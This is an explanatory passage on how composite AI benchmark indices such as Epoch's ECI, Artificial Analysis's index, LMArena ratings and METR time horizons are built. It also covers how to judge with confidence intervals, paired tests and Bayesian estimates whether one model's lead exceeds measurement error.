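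A judge should write down the rivals, the kind of date, the version and weight of each benchmark, the effort setting for each model and who will run the tests. It also helps to save a copy of the results, because Epoch AI recalculates all its index scores together and a model's score can shift when data about other models arrive. If a benchmark proves faulty or its operator replaces it, the judge should report the verdict on both the old list of benchmarks and the new one. In September 2026, the judge would have reported that Fable 5.1 led on the old list and tied with Astra on the new one.

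## How composite indices turn many scores into one number

The method used to combine benchmark scores can change who leads, even when every score stays the same. The best-known indices use four different methods. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of test scores, while Epoch AI uses test scores to estimate a single underlying capability. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models by how often people prefer their answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person.

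### Weighted averages

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and the weights $w_b$ sum to 1, the index is

$$I_m = \sum_b w_b\, s_{mb}$$

Suppose model A scores 90 in coding, 60 in mathematics and 40 in science, while model B scores 80, 70 and 45. With equal weights, B leads 65.0 to 63.3. If coding gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, A leads 74 to 71. If mathematics and science split the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever coding gets more than about 43% of the total. Someone who thinks coding deserves a bit more than a third of the weight could easily change which model leads without meaning to.

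Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses these weights:

| Category (25% each) | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
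| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for an overall score of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have received the same overall score.

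Weighting science and coding equally is a judgment call. For its indices of particular professions, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each kind of task comes up in that work, which at least ties them to something observable. The main index also rewards some things that not everyone would call capability. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight goes to not making up answers, and a model gets no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails. A lab could therefore gain index points by making its model more careful without making it able to do anything new.

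A test's influence on the ranking depends on how much the models' scores vary, as well as on the test's weight. If the leading models all score between 48 and 50 on a test with a 15% weight, that test can separate their totals by at most 0.3 points. A test with a 5% weight can separate them by up to 1.5 points if their scores on it range from 30 to 60.

A weighted average can combine tests of different abilities, but it fixes how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on another. In this index, one percentage point on FrontierCode counts as much as three on GDP.pdf, and going from 90% to 95% on a test counts the same as going from 40% to 45%. Every model also has to take every test. If an index averages only the available scores, a lab can improve its model's standing by skipping the model's worst test. Without its science result, model A would average 75 and beat B easily. Artificial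 Analysis avoids this problem by running all nine tests itself.

Changing the tests in an index can greatly alter the gaps between models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the June 7 ranking, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 points and GPT-5.5 at 60.2. Among models with downloadable weights, MiniMax M3 had 54.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 51.5. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 of the index, in which the four models scored 56, 55, 44 and 44. The order at the top stayed the same, but MiniMax's three-point lead over DeepSeek disappeared, and its distance from Opus grew from less than 7 points to 12. A regulator who defined "near the frontier" as within ten points of the leader would have counted MiniMax M3 under the old version but not the new one. Smaller revisions matter less. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade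 answers, and scores rose slightly while the rankings largely held.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages become unreliable over longer periods because old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They handled the missing scores by adapting item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

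The method uses the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with a separate difficulty and steepness for each benchmark:

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

The letters mean the same as before, with $m$ for the model and $b$ for the benchmark. Epoch calls the steepness $a_b$ the benchmark's slope. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 145, a model with a capability of 150 should score $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, and one with a capability of 153 should score $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. Conversely, if the slope and difficulty are known, a score of 69% implies a capability of about 153.

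Epoch has only the benchmark scores to work from. A computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the program gets no information about when a model came out, who made it or how much computing power went into it.

#### How models that never took the same test can share a scale

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and scored 60%. A third model took both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. Assume both tests have a slope of 0.1. Solving the equation for the third model gives a capability 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty and 8.5 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 22.3 points harder. The old model's capability equals the easy test's difficulty,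 and the new model's is 4.1 points above the hard test's. The new model is therefore about 26 points more capable than the old one.

This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its maker had trained it specifically for the hard test, so that it scored 40% instead of 30%, the hard test would look easier. The estimated gap between the other two models would then shrink to about 22 points, even though their scores hadn't changed. When many models link each pair of tests, one odd result matters much less. The real fit also needs many scores because it has to estimate the slopes, which the example treated as known.

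#### What the numbers mean

The equation depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope would also have no effect on the scores. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

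Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error range on the index, because Epoch fixed their scores. If new results showed that GPT-5's real advantage over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% smaller than Epoch had thought, the two would still be 20 points apart, and every other gap would grow by about 11%. That rescaling can't change the order of the models, but it can push a lead over a threshold set in index points.

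Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity follows from the choice of curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also come from modeling assumptions. An IQ increase from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

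#### How benchmarks get their influence

Before fitting the curve, Epoch adjusts the raw scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch rescales the scores to count 25% as zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch also lowers the maximum score when it knows that a benchmark contains mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers were faulty. Epoch therefore treats 57% as the maximum, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

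Nobody sets the ECI's weights by hand, but the fit implies them. Epoch estimates the noise in each benchmark's results, $\sigma_b$, along with the other quantities. Its equations make a benchmark's pull on a model's capability estimate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{a_b^2\, s_{mb}(1-s_{mb})}{\sigma_b^2}$$

A benchmark therefore affects a model's composite score most when its curve is steep, its results are consistent and the model scores near 50% on it. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has a slope of 0.08. If their results were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have almost seven times as much influence on the composite score of a model at that level.

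A subject also counts for more when the index includes more benchmarks on it. Adding five more coding tests would raise coding's share of the evidence, just as a larger weight would in an average. FrontierMath's hardest tier and its easier tiers enter as separate benchmarks, so a model tested on both has two FrontierMath scores in the fit. Epoch has expanded the index from 41 benchmarks to 59, and it now covers 264 models.

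#### One dimension of capability

The ECI's biggest assumption is that one number per model can predict its scores on every benchmark. If two models have the same capability, the equation gives them the same expected score on any given benchmark. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks, and worse on math, than their general ECI would predict, though the math gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

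Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics to show where a model's ability in one of these fields differs from its general ability. A model with a general score of 155 and a math score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. It could therefore be better at mathematics than a rival with a general score of 157. Epoch also warns that a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so a lab could make a big advance in one field without ranking near the top of the general index.

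Missing scores make specialization harder to notice. The fit uses whatever results exist and, in effect, assumes that the model would have done about as well on the other tests. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but all four could come from coding. A model that is unusually good at coding would then look better overall than it is until someone tested it on other skills. Ho and colleagues also suspected that their method overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had done well on them yet. If so, the first models to do well on a new benchmark may be rated too highly, and their ECI could fall as more results come in.

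#### Taking each model's best setting

Many models can put more or less effort into an answer, so the operator of an index has to decide which setting to score. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it scored the settings separately. Claude Opus 4.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 138.6 to 138.1 without extended reasoning, but Sonnet led by 142.5 to 140.6 with it. GPT-5 scored higher at medium effort (150.0) than at high effort (149.6), although high effort did better on both of the math benchmarks Epoch showed alongside these figures. Epoch may have had results from different sets of benchmarks for the two settings.

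Epoch now takes each model's best score on each benchmark from any setting and uses these scores to estimate one capability value per model. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, and it prevents a lab's cheap setting from making its model look weak. But it may combine scores that no single setting could achieve, and it favors models that have been tested in more settings. If five settings are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, compared with 1.1 points for the better of two.

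The change also redefined a score of 150, which was originally the level of GPT-5 at medium effort and is now the level of GPT-5 with its best result on each benchmark. Comparing a model scored in 2025 with one scored in 2026 therefore requires ECI scores for both from the same edition of the index.

### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, and the website chooses which two models answer. Visitors can vote for the better answer, call a tie or mark both answers as bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the ranking method, announced a dataset of 100,000 votes for other researchers to use. By the following spring, the site had collected more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical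 study of the site.

To turn votes into ratings, the site has used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the units of chess ratings, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, with some rule for ties, such as counting half a win for each side. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, with a rival model in place of the benchmark. The chess system known as Elo uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every game, so its results depend on the order of the games. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

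A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests, one rated 100 points above should win 64%, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. The formula also works for two models that no visitor has ever compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

That prediction assumes each model has a single strength that matters equally against every opponent, so the formula can't represent three models that each beat one of the others, like rock, paper and scissors. It also pools everyone's votes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes such rankings for implicitly assuming that users have the same preferences. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B when the prompt is about coding and 40% when it is about writing. A wins 52% of the votes and ranks first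 if 60% of the prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, but it wins 48% and ranks second if only 40% are about coding. The weight each subject gets therefore depends on what visitors happen to ask about rather than on anyone's decision about how much it should count.

These ratings translate into winning chances, unlike ECI scores or weighted averages. The y-axis essay points out that equal gains in rating don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. If a model's chance of beating a rival rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, its rating goes up by the same amount each time, but its ability may not. Labs have also found ways to influence the ratings.

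The Artificial Analysis index also includes a rating of this kind, for a test called AA-Briefcase. Three AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take turns judging pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis combines their preferences with the results of pass-or-fail checks. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is set at 1,000 to fix the scale, therefore gets 25%. A 100-point lead in the rating adds five percentage points to the score on this test and 0.75 points to the whole index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, which keeps old totals stable, but two models' ratings may come from contests with different sets of opponents.

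### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in units of time, which people can understand without knowing any other model's score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

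To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls each time tasks double in length. If a model has a horizon of two hours and $k$ is 0.6, it should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The ECI uses the same curve, but its difficulty values come from AI models' results rather than from how long tasks take people.

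The term "time horizon" often misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, since it is usually several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers also had little background on the tasks, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

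The choice of a 50% success rate can affect the ranking. The model with the two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. A second model with a 90-minute horizon but a steeper curve, with $k$ equal to 1, would reach 80% at about 34 minutes. The second model therefore leads for people who want reliability, even though the first leads at 50%, where half of attempts fail. METR publishes horizons at both success rates.

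The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for judging the size of a lead than for deciding who has it, because a more capable model still gets a longer horizon.

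METR also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if they aren't. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretched all the human times by the same factor would stretch every model's horizon by the same factor too, so it wouldn't change the ranking. But it could change which models are covered by a rule that applies to horizons above, say, 40 hours.

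The choice of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. By May the best models had reached the limit of what this collection could measure, and METR warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also used a newer index called the MCI.

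Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This was good evidence that the two methods measured something similar, because only METR's relied on human working times. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the ECI's inputs, so if a new model leads on both measures, the two leads are not fully independent evidence.

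### Anthropic's version of the ECI

Anthropic keeps a private variant of the ECI called the AECI, which first appeared in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic uses Epoch's method and adds its own results to Epoch's public data.

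A lab has good reasons to keep such an index. Epoch AI runs its own tests only on models it can access, so it has no results of its own for a model that a lab uses only internally. Anthropic can score a model before deciding whether to release it. It can also write new tests when models master the public ones, and keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. It can focus the index on the work it most needs to track, such as the coding and research that might speed up AI development.

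Anthropic uses the AECI to look for acceleration. It fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first. If the index rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. The ratio depends on which benchmarks are in the index, but not on where the scale starts or how large its units are, so readers can interpret it even if they can't compare AECI scores with Epoch's.

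METR used the AECI to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR cautioned that Anthropic's models might be too closely fitted to the benchmarks, and that the company's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which would make any later speedup look larger. The benchmarks also cover tasks with checkable answers, and progress on less well-defined work may differ.

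The AECI is much less useful for deciding whether Anthropic leads its rivals. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the comparison depends on a handful of models, as it did on the third model in the earlier example, where one unusual score moved the answer by more than four points. The choice of tests may also favor Anthropic. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI and Epoch's index differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch's contains more mathematics. Claude models have tended to do better on coding and agent tasks, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI would predict.

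Outsiders can't settle the matter by recalculating the index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has worked with both METR and Epoch, had to read the values off a published plot. METR had far better access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

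## Deciding whether a lead is larger than the error

A model's score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the test includes and in how the model happens to answer them. Someone comparing a score of 60 with a score of 59 needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap of that size. The same arithmetic applies to single benchmarks, composite indexes and time horizons, but it is easiest to learn on a single benchmark.

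### A two-point lead on 500 questions

Suppose the best earlier model scores 72% on a benchmark of 500 questions and a new model scores 74%. The new model got 370 questions right and the old one 360.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a method for judging such a difference. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the benchmark's designers could have drawn on. People who ask which model is more able want to know which would do better on the whole pool. The new model did better on these 500 questions, but it might not do better on the rest of the pool.

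The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the score on the whole pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a model that scores $s$ on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

This comes to about 2.0 percentage points for each model. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the lead is

$$SE_{\text{lead}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 2.8$$

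A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured lead, from about −3.5 to +7.5 points, so the new model could be several points worse than the old one. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true lead.

But the errors are not independent, because both models took the same test. If the questions happened to be easy, both scores are too high, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared error. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. The standard error of the lead is then

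$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.7 it falls to about 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to between −1.0 and +5.0. It still includes zero.

A correlation of 0.7 means that there are about 335 questions both models got right and 105 both got wrong. Those 440 questions don't help rank the models. Of the other 60, the new model alone got 35 right and the old model alone got 25. A fair coin tossed 60 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

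Testers can get this extra precision without further testing, but only if they have both models' results on each question. Miller asks labs to publish the paired differences and correlations along with the scores. A reader who has only the two scores must either guess the correlation or use the wider interval.

The same calculation, done in reverse before a test is run, gives the smallest lead the test can reliably detect. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a lead at the usual 5% significance level if the true lead is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.3 points for the paired test in the example. Detecting a true lead of 2 points that reliably would take about 2,300 questions. Miller calculates, under different assumptions, that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

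### Repeated runs and related questions

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Testers can reduce this source of error by asking each question $K$ times and averaging the results. The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, then becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies between questions, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between attempts at the same question. More attempts shrink only the second term. If variation between attempts makes up half the variance of the lead in the example, and the measured lead stays at 2 points, four attempts per question would narrow the interval to between −0.4 and +4.4, and unlimited attempts would narrow it only to between −0.1 and +4.1. The remaining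 error comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

Repetition helps most when a test is small. Miller considers a test with 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, and finds that ten attempts per question instead of one lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing the variation between attempts by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A lower temperature can turn a 60% chance of answering a question correctly into 100%, and a 40% chance into zero. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that repetition cannot remove.

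Related questions make the error larger. DROP, the reading test from the Claude 3 comparison, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong at once, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. When every group contains $m$ questions and results within a group have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of

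$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$$

If the 500 questions in the example came in groups of five, and the differences between the two models had a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the paired interval would widen to between −2.5 and +6.5.

Miller measured this effect using Anthropic's models. On DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which translates 250 math problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Claude 3 Opus led the original GPT-4 on DROP by 2.2 points. If each model's standard error were 0.44, the unpaired interval would run from +1.0 to +3.4, a clear lead, but with 1.34 it would run from −1.5 to +5.9.

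### What this does to a table of scores

These errors affect how to interpret much of the Claude 3 table. On HumanEval's 164 questions, Opus scored about two questions above OpenAI's result for the November GPT-4 Turbo and five below Microsoft's, so neither comparison could show which model was better at programming. On GPQA, Opus's 14.7-point lead over the older GPT-4 has an unpaired interval of about +5 to +24, and its lead of about 8 points over the November version has an unpaired interval of about −2 to +18. Anthropic averaged ten runs, and the two models probably found many of the same questions hard, so the real interval should be narrower. The 8-point lead was probably real, though less certain than its size suggested.

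Counting wins can mislead when the tests differ in size. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on a math test with 5,000 questions, and the other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. The second model wins two of the three tests, but only the first has a clear lead. The paired interval for the math test is +1.2 to +3.8, while the intervals for HumanEval and MGSM both include zero.

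Averaging many tests reduces the error but does not remove it. If each of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index had a standard error of 2 points, the weights in version 5.0.1 would give the index a standard error of about 0.7. The interval for the difference between two models would then extend about 2 points either way, or about 1 point if their errors had a correlation of 0.7. Several leads that made news in 2026 were one point, which is inside the first interval and at about the edge of the second.

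### Why the model in first place looks too good

The model at the top of a list usually got there through both ability and luck. Suppose ten models are equally able, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The mean of the ten scores should be about right, but the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high and about 1 point above the second-highest.

The overstatement grows with the number of models compared. The highest of $k$ such scores is too high by an average of $e_k$ standard errors, where $e_k$ is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The overstatement is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because their errors are then correlated. If the correlation among ten models' errors is 0.7, the winner's score is about 1.7 points too high instead of 3. The score of a model that is far better than the rest is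 hardly inflated, because it would come first without luck. The effect is largest when the leading models are close together, as they have been since 2023.

This can produce either of the two errors. A narrow first place is probably partly luck, but the record that a new model has to beat is inflated for the same reason. Suppose a new model really is 2 points better than each of ten equally able rivals, again with independent standard errors of 2 points. It will come first only about a third of the time, so a judge who looked only for first places would usually miss the advance.

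Retesting the leader and the runner-up on new questions removes the inflation, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second. Rerunning the old questions isn't enough, since a model that those questions happened to suit will do well on them again.

### Failing to find a lead does not prove parity

The interval of −1.0 to +5.0 doesn't establish a lead. But it allows the new model to be 4 or 5 points better, so the common conclusion that the models are equal doesn't follow.

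Statisticians check for parity with an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to lie inside the margin. For a margin $\delta$ and a measured lead $\hat{d}$, the condition is

$$-\delta < \hat{d} - 1.96\,SE \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{d} + 1.96\,SE < \delta$$

With a margin of 2 points, the interval would have to lie between −2 and +2 to show parity. It extends to +5.0, so the test shows neither a lead nor parity. A larger test couldn't show parity either if the measured lead stayed at 2 points, because half the interval would always lie above +2. Many statisticians use 1.645 instead of 1.96 when testing for parity, which tests each side at the 5% level, but the conclusion in this example is the same.

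A lead and parity aren't opposites, either. A very precise test could find a lead that is certainly real and certainly smaller than the margin. The possible results with a 2-point margin are:

| 95% interval for the lead | Does it show a lead? | Does it show parity within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| +1.0 to +5.0 | Yes | No |
| −1.5 to +1.5 | No | Yes |
| −1.0 to +5.0 | No | No |

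Showing that two models are about equal takes more evidence than people tend to expect. If the two models in the example were truly equal, testers would need about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they were within 2 points of each other.

If everyone treats "no significant difference" as a finding of parity, a lab that has promised not to pull ahead could therefore improve its chance of a favorable verdict by choosing a small, noisy test. Suppose its new model really is 4 points better than the best rival. With the same correlation of 0.7, a 500-question test would detect the lead about 74% of the time, and a 100-question test only about 21% of the time.

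A model exactly as good as its rival will almost certainly come out ahead on at least one of ten noisy tests, and its lab can market that result as a lead if nobody asks for error bars.

Whoever makes a claim should have to prove it. A lab that advertises a lead should show that its interval lies above zero. A lab that has promised not to lead by more than 2 points should show that the upper end of its interval is no higher than +2. Only the upper end matters here, because falling behind wouldn't break the promise. In the example the upper end is +5.0, so the lab has not shown that it kept its promise. On a test with 100 questions the upper end would be almost +9. Under this rule a noisy test makes it harder for the lab to prove its claim, which gives it a reason to pay for a better test.

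### The Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index

Composite indices have the same problem, but with more sources of error. In the ECI, a mistake in the estimated difficulty or slope of any benchmark can affect the ranking. In November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates this uncertainty. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the change as a move from a frequentist method to a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

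Confidence intervals, a frequentist tool, describe how often a procedure would succeed if testers repeated it. They don't give the probability that one model is better than another, but a Bayesian analysis can. It starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them using the scores. A computer usually does this by generating thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with sets that explain the scores well appearing more often. The probability that model A is better than model B is the share of sets in which A has the higher capability.

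In the 500-question example, the new model leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1.5. If the judge starts with no view about which model is better, there is about a 90% probability that the new model is better, but only a 50% probability that it is better by more than 2 points. Reporting these probabilities is more useful than reporting only that the interval includes zero, because they separate whether the new model is better from how much better it is.

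Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A judge who declared a lead whenever the probability was 72% would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, but would have no better grounds for declaring parity.

The 99% figure is surprising at first because the ranges around individual ECI scores have been wide. Under the old method, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 each had a range of about 158 to 170. If the errors were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in an earlier edition of the index. Under the same assumption, that 2-point gap would mean only a 68% probability that Astra was the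 better model.

Part of the explanation may be that the gap has grown, since Astra's score had reached 169 by November. The new method moved scores by only about one point on average among models stronger than the original GPT-4. But even a 5-point gap would give a probability of only 88% if the errors were independent. A probability of 99% implies that the standard error of the difference is about 2 points if the gap is 5, and less than 1 if it is still 2. Much of the uncertainty in each score must therefore be shared, as it is when two models are scored on the same benchmark. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of that benchmark, both scores are too high, but their order may still be right. Two models' ranges can therefore overlap even when the data support a clear ranking.

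The size of this shared error also matters for the newest record. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, which is 5 points above Astra, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. There would be about a 12% chance that Astra was really the better model if the errors were independent and as large as the old ranges imply, but less than a 1% chance if the standard error of the lead were 2 points.

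Even a 99% probability depends on the assumptions behind it. The index assumes that one number describes each model, but in Lee's figures Fable 5.1 led Astra on software engineering by 167 to 164 while trailing it overall. A judge worried about AI that writes software would have been confident about the wrong model. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores also matters. The S-shaped curve relating capability to score never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Clipping replaces it with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% implies a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 69 points. Other benchmarks pull the estimate back toward a reasonable value, but this seemingly minor choice can still affect the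 model at the top.

### Two new looks at METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons have especially wide intervals. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In autumn 2026, statisticians Fithian and Drew Nguyen of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for errors that these intervals leave out. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler also did so separately that autumn.

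Fithian and Nguyen tested whether dropping METR's straight-line link between difficulty and doublings of human time improved predictions. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, then predicted the results on each group using curves fitted to the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than a straight-line version on all twelve scores they used.

Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Error bars cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to include, and METR did not include the chance that its curve had the wrong shape.

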